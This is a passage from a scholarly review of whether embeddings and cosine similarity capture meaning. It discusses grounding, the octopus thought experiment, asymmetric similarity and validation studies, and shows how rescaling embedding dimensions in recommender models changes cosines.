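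According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023), Harnad's criticism covered only programs that manipulate symbols, while Searle's also covered neural networks. Harnad also thought the problem had a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. A system would first form analogue copies of what reaches its senses, then reduce them to the features that identify each kind of thing. Names for these kinds would give it a grounded basic vocabulary, and it could build the rest by combining words. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. On this account, the trouble with a text-only embedding is that it has no connection to the senses, not that it is a list of numbers.

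Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a language model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. They reason that meaning relates form to something outside language, that such a model receives only form, and that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.

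They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, so it learns to predict B's replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it has seen them in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to when A mentioned those. When a bear is chasing A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

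The octopus's knowledge of "coconut" is close to what a static embedding records. But Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that learning from form would eventually fail a sensitive enough test. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but they also learn from human feedback and often from images, and Bender and Koller allow that a system with such extra data could learn some meaning. The chatbots' success therefore doesn't refute the argument, though it does make performance a poor test of it. Bender and Koller also said that, without meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers that language models are too small to memorise even their training text, so they have to find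 more general ways of guessing.

The premise that text contains only one side of the relation is open to doubt. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any examples of what the programs do when they run. Asking it to run one would be unfair, they say, because the training data lack the necessary information. But they acknowledge that programmers also publish unit tests, which state what result a piece of code should give for a particular input. They reply that the learner's developer would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret these tests. That seems too strong. If a test states that add(3, __) should equal 7, the best guess for the gap is 4, and a model that reliably makes such guesses has learned something about what "add" does. Java is a special case, however, because programmers can write a program's output down as text,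 which they can't do with a physical object such as a coconut.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence from how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn an object's name more readily when they and an adult are both attending to it. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of learners learning differently.

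Bender and Koller accept that embeddings capture some aspects of meaning, including similarity, which they call a weak reflection of actual meaning. So even if their argument succeeds, it does not show that embeddings carry no meaning. They conclude that an embedding is not itself a meaning, and this conclusion depends on a definition of meaning that a conceptual role theorist would reject.

Another argument concerns the sentences that chatbots write, not their embeddings. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on her intention. If an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to spell the same sentence,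 it would mean nothing, though a passer-by might read it as English. Grindrod (2024) argues instead that a model's outputs can have meaning, even if the model has no thoughts, because they depend on a language that already exists. Either view is compatible with embeddings containing much information about meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye's one claim about embeddings is that a model encodes "bat" identically in both senses. This is true of the table of embeddings a transformer starts from, but not of the contextual embeddings it computes afterwards.

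### Similarity, entailment and truth

The next argument applies to cosine similarity whatever the embeddings are made from. The cosine is symmetric, so it cannot show that being a dog implies being an animal but not the reverse. It also comes in degrees, while that implication has no exceptions. Unlike the sentence "Rex is a dog", a cosine is neither true nor false. If the argument is right, a cosine cannot be a meaning and cannot show what follows from what.

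This is true of the cosine, but it doesn't follow for the embeddings. Suppose that "dog" occurs in four contexts and that "animal" occurs in the same four and twelve more. If each context counts as 1 or 0, the dot product is 4 and the vectors' lengths are 2 and 4, so the cosine is 4/8 = 0.5 in either order. But "animal" occurs in all four of the contexts of "dog", a share of 1, while "dog" occurs in only 4 of the 16 contexts of "animal", a share of 0.25. The vectors contain this asymmetry, and the cosine leaves it out. The contexts of real words don't nest this neatly (people "walk the dog" but rarely "walk the animal"), so experiments are needed to find out whether real embeddings contain the asymmetry.

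The point about truth is also weaker than it seems. A map can represent Paris and Rome even though the distance measured between them is not a place. Similarly, a cosine could measure how alike two meanings are without being a meaning. The harder question is whether a sentence's embedding has truth conditions. Bender and Koller say that it would need an interpretation, such as a way of testing it against the world, and that a model's internal representations lack one.

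An engineer can partly supply one by training a classifier on pairs of sentences that people have labelled for whether the first implies the second. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from such labels. Søgaard goes further and thinks it odd to deny that language models have learned inferential relations, given how well they do on tests of entailment. But these tests assess a whole network, which can treat its two inputs differently, so success on them is not evidence that a cosine could do the same job.

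Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that people's judgements of similarity are often asymmetric. This challenges a possible defence of the cosine, that it was only supposed to measure similarity and that similarity is symmetric. Of 69 Israeli students asked which of two phrases they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Tversky then asked two groups of 77 students to rate 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. On average, the students judged the less prominent country more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

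Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A and B) − αf(A but not B) − βf(B but not A)

where f measures how noticeable a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People who ask how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so the features that only a has count for more, and α is larger than β. As an invented example, let the shared features of North Korea and China add up to 5, those of North Korea alone to 2, and those of China alone to 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 1.2 = 2.8. China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.6.

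The wording of the question probably doesn't fully explain the students' answers, because Tversky and a colleague found a similar asymmetry when they flashed pairs of letters on a screen and asked whether the two were identical. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 per cent of cases when the letter they were judging formed part of the reference letter, as F forms part of E, and in 12.4 per cent when the roles were reversed.

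No symmetric formula can reproduce these results, so the cosine falls short even as a model of how people judge similarity. But this may not matter much in practice. Tversky wrote that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, and his formula becomes symmetric when the question is how similar two things are to each other. The asymmetry he found also differs from implication, since North Korea's being like China does not imply anything about China the way being a dog implies being an animal.

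### Relabelling the words

Suppose a program swaps the words "dog" and "car" throughout a corpus. In Lenci's small example, "dog" and "cat" had a cosine of 0.96. After the swap, "car" and "cat" would have that cosine, because "car" now appears where "dog" did. If the program shuffled the entire vocabulary this way, the cosine values would stay the same but belong to different pairs of words.

A more troubling version keeps the text the same and changes what the words are about. Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They point out that if the statistics of the text were the same, a model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. The argument is that cosines depend only on the patterns in a text, and the same patterns could occur in texts about different things, so the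 cosines do not determine what any word is about.

One reply is that the statistics could not easily stay the same. Suppose speakers of English* use "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, and otherwise talk as we do. They will write that dogs purr and cats bark, so their texts will differ from ours. To remove the difference, they would also have to swap "purr" with "bark", then "kitten" with "puppy", and each swap would disturb other sentences. The swaps can remove every difference only if the world, as people describe it, has a matching symmetry, as the circle of months does when considered on its own. A rich enough pattern may have no such symmetry, and so may fit the world in only one way. Even Lenci's four words have six different cosines among them, so any reshuffling of the words changes the table.

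But knowing that nobody can reshuffle a pattern unnoticed does not tell us what the pattern is about. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we are free to choose the relation between its members. Someone could match "dog", "cat", "car" and "van" with four towns and define a relation that holds between the first two towns to degree 0.96, and so on for the other pairs. Søgaard answers that the match is not trivial, because the cosine is a fixed measure and the relations in a model have to be ones that people can recognise, such as distance in time or being a kind of something.

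This answer is only partial, because it doesn't specify which relation among real animals and vehicles the cosines should match. If any relation will do, Newman's objection stands. If it has to be a natural one, such as likeness in appearance or behaviour, a unique match becomes plausible, but the theorist, not the cosines, supplies that restriction.

Søgaard supports his view by pointing out that word embeddings can be aligned across languages and with representations of images. He argues that these alignments would be impossible if models had learned only relations between pieces of text. He distinguishes weak reference, to some other representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence for weak reference. He also requires that the alignment help explain why the model succeeds, which rules out coincidence. As evidence that it does, he cites studies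 in which models did better on practical tasks the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of knowledge bases. But better training data could produce both closer matches and better results, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

Relabelling also affects words that do not refer to objects. Conceptual role theories seem to work especially well for "and". Two rules describe its role: from two claims one may infer their conjunction, and from the conjunction one may infer either claim. Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. A lamp wired through two switches lights only when both are on, but the circuit does not mean "and". The rules describe conjunction only if the items they connect are already claims that can be true or false. A defender can reply that a language model's "and" belongs to a far larger pattern than the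 circuit does. That again raises the question of whether a large enough pattern fits only one interpretation.

### Whether success is evidence of meaning

The fourth argument is that good outputs do not show that nearness between embeddings is semantic. Grindrod had suggested that the usefulness of embeddings across many language tasks partly vindicates the distributional hypothesis. *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a post on a blog hosted by the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, replies that this amounts to saying that the outputs must have meaning because they seem all right to us. The post argues that in word2vec people specified the measure of nearness by hand and could have tried another, while a transformer learns its own notion of nearness, which may have nothing to do with meaning. Many notions of nearness could produce the same good outputs in the cases people check but different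 outputs in other cases.

People chose the cosine for word2vec, just as they chose the formulas for measuring inflation and intelligence. Choosing a measure by hand is circular only if the results used to choose it are also the evidence for it. Landauer and Dumais came close to this when they reported the number of dimensions that did best on their vocabulary test. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a formula before testing it on new words. The complaint also doesn't fit sentence embeddings from contrastive training, where the engineer builds the cosine into the training itself. The corresponding risk there is that the test pairs resemble the training pairs too closely.

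The post also says that any measure of nearness a model learns differs from the intended one infinitely often, and that this causes models' strange errors. Infinitely many errors among infinitely many possible sentences could still be very rare, so this does not show how reliable the measure is in practice. The charge of circularity is therefore too strong. Grindrod makes an ordinary inference from success to a possible explanation of it. Its weakness is that there may be other explanations.

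This matters for how Grindrod separates large language models from simpler ones. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, and few people would say it has grasped any meanings. Grindrod's answer, as the post quotes it, is that a large model has also analysed the hidden factors that lead people to use a word. The post correctly objects that outputs alone cannot establish this, which is a reason to examine the model's internal states directly, as probes do.

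A footnote in the post goes further, claiming that embeddings do not form a true vector space because adding them or multiplying them by a number does not preserve meaning. This is mathematically wrong. A vector space is a set whose members can be added together and multiplied by numbers according to certain rules, and the set of all lists of 300 real numbers is one. The embeddings of a vocabulary are finitely many points in that space. The sum of "dog" and "cat" usually isn't the embedding of any word, but it is still a point in the space.

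The real dispute is whether addition and multiplication correspond to anything in meaning. Doubling the embedding of "dog" does not give the meaning of something twice as dog-like, and it leaves the cosine unchanged. Addition sometimes does have a semantic reading. Søgaard cites work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that language models encode some abstract relations by adding the same vector to different words. But adding static embeddings loses the order of the words, so such a reading cannot be assumed in general. The rules for a vector space also do not define angles. Measuring them requires an extra definition, which supports the post's more modest point that how to measure nearness is a further choice.

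### Predicting words without semantics

Grammar, rather than meaning, might explain the success of embeddings. Mickus (2023), in *Distributional, yes—but semantics?*, asks whether predicting a word from its context requires semantics. Some contexts restrict the meaning of a missing word, such as "This is the way we eat in __", which needs something like a place name. Others mainly restrict its grammar, such as "I think this game is really __", which needs an adjective, but almost any adjective will do. Training on word prediction rewards a model for using both kinds of clue.

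Mickus's first piece of evidence comes from work with Segonne on a model that writes dictionary definitions from contextual embeddings. The task is based on the idea that a good embedding should contain enough meaning to produce a definition. They trained the model on common words, and it scored no worse on rare ones. They examined 800 of its definitions by hand and found that 36.5 per cent relied on how the word was built, such as "clacky: Resembling or characteristic of clacking". The rest were more often inaccurate or badly written, but the standard automatic score, which counts words shared with the real definition, did not distinguish the two groups.

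Mickus concludes that a program can partly solve some semantic tasks without semantics. The definitions do show that the automatic score is a poor measure. But the model also had to learn that "-y" can mean "resembling", which is a fact about meaning, even if it doesn't explain what clacking is.

He also compared how easily classifiers could read grammar and meaning from embeddings. Parts of speech, such as noun and verb, generally needed simpler classifiers and gave more accurate results than broad categories of meaning, such as "person" or "artifact". For whole sentences, similarity scores based on embeddings agreed better with similarity of grammatical structure than with similarity between diagrams of the sentences' meaning. The gap may exist partly because grammar is easier to detect, since being a verb affects nearly every context in which a word appears. The two kinds of information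 also overlap. Søgaard notes that a model that separates verbs from nouns may look very much like one that separates processes from things.

An earlier comparison, in Mickus's *On the Status of Word Embeddings as Implementations of the Distributional Hypothesis* (2022), is less informative. Mickus reasoned that if embeddings and dictionaries both represent word meaning, they should agree about which words are alike. He compared distances between word2vec embeddings with distances between definitions in five languages, and reported correlations from about −0.04 to 0.09. But he measured the distance between two definitions by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. "The fifth day of the week" and "The sixth day of the week" are close by this measure, while good definitions of "sofa" and "couch" could be far apart because they share few words. The low correlations may therefore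 reflect the measure more than the embeddings.

Mickus's results only partly answer his question. A model can make many good predictions from grammar alone, but it would predict badly in sentences like the one about eating if it had no information about what words mean. The cosine is hard to interpret because it combines every dimension of the embeddings into one score. "Walked" and "jumped" may have a high cosine partly because both describe ways of moving and partly because both are past-tense verbs, and the score does not show how much each similarity contributes.

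## The view that cosine similarity is a useful proxy for meaning and needs validation

Some researchers think cosine similarity can be useful even when it measures more than meaning. The cosine of "walked" and "jumped" mixes meaning with grammar, much as a bathroom scale weighs a person's clothes along with the person. Researchers can use the score without deciding whether an embedding is a meaning, but they need to know whether it rises and falls with what they want to measure, and what else affects it.

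Psychologists call this kind of evidence evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a measure tracks what it is named after rather than something that merely accompanies it. A written arithmetic test, for instance, may partly measure reading ability. A test can also be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, and the same is true of cosine similarity.

### Replies to common objections

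In *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) looked for misconceptions about embeddings, mostly static ones, in the 1,000 most-cited articles that refer to Landauer and Dumais's 1997 paper. A common misconception is that the cosine measures how often two words occur together. Suppose "physician" and "doctor" never occur near each other, but "physician" occurs 4 times near "patient", 5 times near "hospital" and 3 times near "medicine", while "doctor" occurs 10, 10 and 7 times near the same words. The dot product of their count vectors is 40 + 50 + 21 = 111 and the vectors' lengths are √50 and √249, so their cosine is 0.995.

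Günther and colleagues mention a 2018 study that used cosines from latent semantic analysis as a measure of co-occurrence. Such a measure would give "physician" and "doctor" nearly the highest possible score, although the two words never occur together. There is nothing wrong with the cosines themselves, but they should not be called a measure of co-occurrence.

Another objection is that embeddings are only engineering tools or statistics about language, so we can't learn anything about the mind from them. Günther and colleagues reply that the models start from the hypothesis that people learn words by picking up regularities in experience, and that a program that implements this hypothesis makes it easier to test. They add that a theory is psychological if it is about the mind, and that only experiments can show whether it is a good one.

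In several other replies, Günther and colleagues defend embeddings with something other than the cosine. Critics say that a single embedding cannot represent both senses of "mouse". Günther and colleagues plot its 50 nearest neighbours, which fall into groups for the computer device, the animal and the laboratory animal. Another objection is that the individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing. Günther and colleagues accept this for word2vec, but cite a classifier that predicted from a word's embedding whether the thing it names is dangerous. Critics also object that similarity is often asymmetric, and Günther and colleagues answer with Walter Kintsch's formula, which gives Korea a high similarity to China but China a low similarity to Korea. These replies defend the embeddings well, but they also suggest that the cosine leaves out much of what the embeddings contain.

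Günther and colleagues treat the lack of sensory experience as a practical limitation, because the theory doesn't require the contexts to be text. Landauer and Dumais had already suggested adding pictures with and without rabbits to their table of contexts. Text also carries some information about the physical world. Louwerse and Zwaan found that positions computed from the embeddings of city names correlated with the cities' real locations, and a later study found the same correlation for Middle-earth.

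People who hold this view concede that no single model is best at everything. Word2vec beats older models on most tests, but topic models, which describe each word by the subjects it tends to appear in, are better at predicting which word people will think of when they hear another. The number of dimensions and the width of the context also affect tasks differently, so settings that suit one task may not suit another.

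### The distributional paradox

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics: Meaning Through Culture and Interaction*, describe a "distributional paradox". Models without bodies or senses predict which words people find similar and which words help them recognise other words faster. Yet the models have the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, because someone who looked up "cat" in word2vec's embeddings would find only more words.

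They think the paradox arises because people confuse a model of what words mean in a language with a model of the concepts in a person's head. A cat owner and someone with an allergy understand each other when they talk about cats, so a word's meaning cannot be everything it brings to mind. They propose that meaning lies, at least partly, in patterns of use that a community shares. A large body of text records many of these patterns, so a model can learn them without copying any speaker's mental processes. They compare this to aerodynamics, where a good theory of airflow does not have to explain how engineers design aircraft, though it would help someone work out how a mysterious flying machine stays up.

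The rest of Contreras Kallens and Christiansen's explanation is about cultural evolution. Each generation learns its language from other people, and patterns of use change to suit what people can learn and need to communicate. Over time the patterns come to reflect the bodies and surroundings of the people who use them. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen say that these shared patterns become partly "grounded by proxy", and that a model can learn them from text.

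They call this answer tentative, and a simpler one may be enough. People who have seen cats write about cats, so text contains information about cats whether or not the language has evolved to suit its learners. Cultural evolution could still help explain why a statistical learner finds the patterns so easily, but they do not test that explanation against the simpler one.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen's point that an embedding describes the usage of whoever wrote the text is the more useful part of their argument for someone measuring with cosines. They note that large language models lean towards the culture of American English because of their training data. A cosine from such a model may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere use the same word.

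### Prediction and measurement

A search engine only has to rank useful documents near the top, but a psychologist who reports that two questionnaires have a cosine of 0.62 has to explain what the number means. In *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, Plisiecki (2026) argues that researchers mostly build and test embeddings for prediction and retrieval, and that the resulting embeddings can be poor scientific instruments. As an example, he cites Wulff and Mata, who used cosines to search 459 psychological scales for those that have different names but measure the same thing, and those that share a name but measure different things. Some of the results looked sensible, but the cosine threshold for flagging a pair was largely arbitrary.

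Plisiecki proposes four criteria for a usable instrument. First, distances and directions should be stable and easy to interpret. One test is whether cosines stay much the same when the model is trained on different samples of a corpus. Second, a researcher should be able to trace a result back to words. If a direction is supposed to represent social class, people who look at the words nearest to it, without knowing what it represents, should agree that the words concern class.

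His third criterion is that embeddings should respond more to meaning than to punctuation, word frequency or how a program splits words into pieces. Plisiecki suggests dividing the similarity of texts that differ only on the surface by the similarity of texts that look alike but mean different things. Suppose "The shop is open" has a cosine of 0.9 with "the shop is open!" and 0.6 with "The ship is open". The ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that a surface change lowers the score as much as a change of subject. The ratio would be hard to compare across models because anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a few directions, raises both cosines and pushes the ratio towards 1.

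Plisiecki's fourth criterion is that the space should resemble human categories, though he says this should not override reliability. People find "chair" easier to name and learn than the broader "furniture" or the narrower "kitchen chair". He would therefore check whether similarities in the space match people's judgements of typicality more closely at the level of "chair" than at the other two levels.

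He finds static embeddings attractive because they already meet much of this list. Each word has one embedding, so a researcher can average the embeddings of words for "large", do the same for "small", and see where other words fall along the line between the two averages. Researchers have recovered people's ratings of size, danger and wetness this way. Anyone can check the result by looking at neighbouring words, and capital letters and punctuation mostly don't affect the embeddings. Contextual embeddings contain more information about grammar and word position, and the researcher has to justify the choice of layer.

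Plisiecki admits that static embeddings blend the senses of a word and that their neighbour lists can be unstable. He reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of embedding on his criteria, so his preference for static embeddings rests on other people's findings. Static embeddings suit studies of single concepts better than studies of sentence meaning, because averaging them loses word order.

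### The Proxy Presumption

Some researchers measure how original a scientific paper is by its cosine distance from earlier papers, and call that distance novelty. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) objects to naming a distance after a concept when nobody has checked that it tracks the concept. A paper might be far from earlier work because it has a new idea or because it uses different jargon.

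They show the problem with an idealised embedding that divides cleanly into a part c for the concept of interest and a part z for everything else, such as topic. The cosine of two texts is then

cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

Two articles about nuclear power, one for it and one against, can have a high cosine similarity even though the writers' attitudes are opposed. If the concept c is the writer's attitude, each embedding has a concept part and a topic part perpendicular to it. If the concept parts have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and the articles share a topic part of length 3, the dot product of the embeddings is 9 − 1 = 8. Each embedding has length √10, so the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The cosine of the concept parts alone is −1.

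An article in favour of school uniforms has the same concept part as the article in favour of nuclear power, which contributes 1 to the dot product. If the topic parts are at right angles, they contribute nothing, and the cosine is 1/10 = 0.1. Anyone who used the cosine to measure agreement in attitude would wrongly conclude that the articles for and against nuclear power agreed and the two favourable articles did not. Straight-line distance leads to the same mistake, with a squared distance of 4 for the first pair and 18 for the second. The mistake disappears if the topic is held fixed, because a second article in favour of nuclear power would have a cosine of 1 with the first, above the opposing article's 0.8. The cosine can therefore be informative when articles share a topic, even though it can mislead when their topics differ.

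Li and colleagues also offer a proof, but it has less bearing on the cosine than they suggest. If the concept and the other factors are hidden quantities that vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width, then plotting them together gives a cloud that looks the same from every direction. We can rotate this cloud, adjust the rule that turns hidden quantities into texts to undo the rotation, and get the same texts with the same probabilities. The correct orientation therefore can't be determined from the texts alone, and nothing in them would lead a program to give the concept its own dimension.

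In the nuclear power example, the two embeddings can be written as (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with attitude as the first number. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (−1.41, 2.83) and (−2.83, 1.41). The first numbers now have the same sign, so we can no longer tell from them that the writers disagree. But the dot product is still 8 and the lengths are √10, so the cosine remains 0.8, as it would after any rotation. The proof shows that we cannot read a concept off a single dimension without further evidence. Since rotation doesn't change the cosine, Li and colleagues' case against it has to depend on their formula.

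### Checking a measure

Li and colleagues propose a validation routine. Researchers first define the concept, list what might contaminate the measure, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the concept. They then try to reduce the contamination, for example by replacing names with placeholders. They can also have a language model rewrite a paper without its claims to novelty, score both versions, and subtract one score from the other.

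The last stage is a set of tests. The score should stay about the same when researchers make harmless changes, such as switching to a similar model. It should agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings, and separate texts that experts judged high on the concept from those they judged low. If, in theory, the concept affects a later outcome, the score should help predict it. Li and colleagues give most weight to whether the score adds information beyond topic, length and style.

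Li and colleagues argue that agreement with human ratings is not enough to validate a score, because the ratings and the score can share a fault. For example, a toxicity score may match human labels partly because both the program and the people labelling the texts treat African American English as toxic. Li and colleagues also doubt that larger models will solve the problem, since an embedding that preserves everything about a text preserves its topic and style too.

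Li and colleagues tried two of the tests on a measure of gratitude, using short comments that people had labelled for emotion. The measure was the probability that a comment expressed gratitude, computed from its sentence embedding. Eight versions of the measure agreed well on 2,000 comments, with a reliability of 0.85 out of 1. But word-count features meant to represent topic accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the score. When they added the score to features of topic, length and style, the chance of ranking a grateful comment above one that wasn't grateful rose from 96.6 to 98.3 per cent.

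Li and colleagues take the 78 per cent as evidence that the score can largely be predicted from contaminating factors. But the topic features count words such as "thanks", which people usually use to express gratitude, so predicting the score from them does not show that it measures the wrong thing. The test depends on separating the evidence for a concept from its contaminants, and here the two overlap. One error they list is stronger evidence of a problem, because the measure gave a high score to a comment that thanked someone sarcastically and then called them ungrateful.

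Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven included solid evidence of reliability, but none fully showed that its measure was distinct from contaminants such as topic and style. The sample is small, and they did not report having a second person code the papers independently. Still, the results suggest that researchers check whether a score is repeatable far more often than they check what it measures.

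In one such check, described in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words and compared the definitions using sentence embeddings. The average cosine was 0.69 between two people's definitions of "rose", 0.60 between definitions of "rose" and "flower", and 0.33 between definitions of "rose" and "jacket". The cosine clearly separated the concepts, even though the embedded text left out the opening words that named them.

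They then tested whether cosine similarity could measure how one person's concept differs from another's. Participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and people repeated their own choices 89 per cent of the time. But predictions based on another participant's definition were still right 60.6 per cent of the time.

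The published counts also show that always choosing the more popular answer would have been right 72 per cent of the time, though the cosine measure did not use information about which answer was more popular. Durstewitz and Buehler's measure therefore works much better for telling concepts apart than for telling people apart. This fits the idea that embeddings mainly capture shared usage, although a definition of 100 to 150 characters may also contain little information about what its writer pictures.

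### Measuring agreement between opinions

On some online platforms, people discuss public issues by writing short statements and voting on each other's. The organisers want to predict which statements a person would support without asking about every one, and cosine similarity seems a natural way to do this. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested the idea on 11 datasets with 1,462 participants. For each participant, they took a text the person had written and two statements the person had rated differently. They counted cosine similarity as correct if the text was closer to the higher-rated statement.

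With four widely used models, the cosine was correct 58 to 65 per cent of the time. This is better than chance, but possibly only because people who agree tend to use the same words. To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the words, and the other kept most of the words and reversed the opinion. In one example, a participant wrote that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. The version saying "illegal" had a cosine of 0.87 with the original, while the version that kept the opinion had 0.82. They made 875 such sets and counted the cosine as correct if the paraphrase was closer to the original than the reversed version was.

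| Model | Correct on real statements (%) | Correct on rewritten statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 |

The rewritten statements show that wording outweighs opinion when the two conflict. They do not quite support Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the cosine's success on real statements comes almost entirely from wording and similar features that happen to go with opinion, because opinion could still help when the wording is equally close. The test also uses conflicts made on purpose, so it does not measure how often they arise in ordinary discussion. It does show that a person who reads a high cosine as agreement could be badly wrong.

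Blair and colleagues then asked whether the embeddings contained the missing information. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn a projection, a formula that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. Distances between these shorter lists gave the right answer for 77.6 per cent of the real comparisons and 81.1 per cent of the rewritten ones, although the training included no rewritten statements. They had also retrained a version of the model on invented examples to pay less attention to wording, and it scored 68.6 per cent on real statements and 80.0 per cent on rewritten ones. The projection needed only about 50 comparisons per topic to do better than this version on real statements.

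So the model had encoded opinion, but ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little weight. The model was working as intended, since people train such models largely to find texts on the same subject. Someone searching for statements about religion and the law would want both the "legal" and "illegal" versions.

### What this view concedes

People who treat the cosine as a measuring tool can accept much of the view that embeddings represent meaning. The projection that Blair and colleagues learned is strong evidence that embeddings can contain information about what people think, even when the cosine misses it. Günther and colleagues go further and regard embeddings as a serious candidate for a theory of how people store word meanings. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen accept the term "meanings" for shared patterns of language use, as long as nobody confuses these patterns with what is in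 a speaker's mind.

People who hold this view also agree with sceptics that a high cosine does not prove that two texts mean the same thing, and that good results on a task do not show what produced them. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen accept that embeddings do not explain how a person uses "cat" to refer to a cat. Validation cannot explain this either, because it compares scores with ratings, votes or expert opinion, all of which come from people who already understand the words.

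## Whether the cosine is fixed by what the model has learned

Checking cosines against ratings or votes makes sense only if a model has one definite cosine for each pair of items. Some models don't, because their training determines what they predict but not the scale of each embedding dimension, and rescaling a dimension changes the cosines. The same freedom to rescale came up earlier with word2vec, where different vectors can give the same dot products.

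### A recommender with two users

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this problem at Netflix using a simple recommender system, because its equations have exact solutions. Such a system gives every user and film an embedding and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their embeddings. Engineers then often use the cosine between two films' embeddings to measure how alike the films are, although training didn't use that cosine.

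Suppose Ann's scores for two films are 3 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 3. Each row of this table reproduces all four scores exactly:

| Film 1 | Film 2 | Ann | Ben | Cosine of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | (2, −1/3) | −0.8 |

In the second row, the films' first coordinates are three times as large as in the first row and the users' are a third as large, so the changes cancel in every prediction. Ann's score for film 1 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 in the first row and 2/3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 3 in the second. But the cosine between the films rises from 0 to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Multiplying the films' first coordinates by s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can be anything between −1 and 1. The cosine between Ann and Ben also changes, from 0.6 in the first row to −0.38 in the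 second and 0.95 in the third.

Stretching leaves the cosine of two films with identical embeddings at 1, but it can change the cosine of films that are only partly alike, which includes nearly every pair anyone would want to compare.

Whether a recommender has this freedom depends on how engineers train it. Let X be the table of scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model of Steck and colleagues has a table B of item embeddings and a second table A, also with one row per item. It computes a user's embedding by adding up the rows of A for the items the user has consumed, so the user embeddings are XA and the predictions are XABᵀ. Training makes the predictions close to X, with a penalty on large numbers so that the model does not fit accidents in the data. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies to the product of the tables:

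‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The other applies to the user and item embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in a table, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The product penalty is equivalent to dropout, which randomly deletes parts of the input during training. Steck and colleagues note that models trained with the product penalty often predict new data better than models trained with separate penalties, which resemble the "weight decay" used in deep learning.

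A diagonal matrix D multiplies each dimension by its own number. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. Under the product penalty, the formula depends on A and B only through this product, so every choice of D is equally good.

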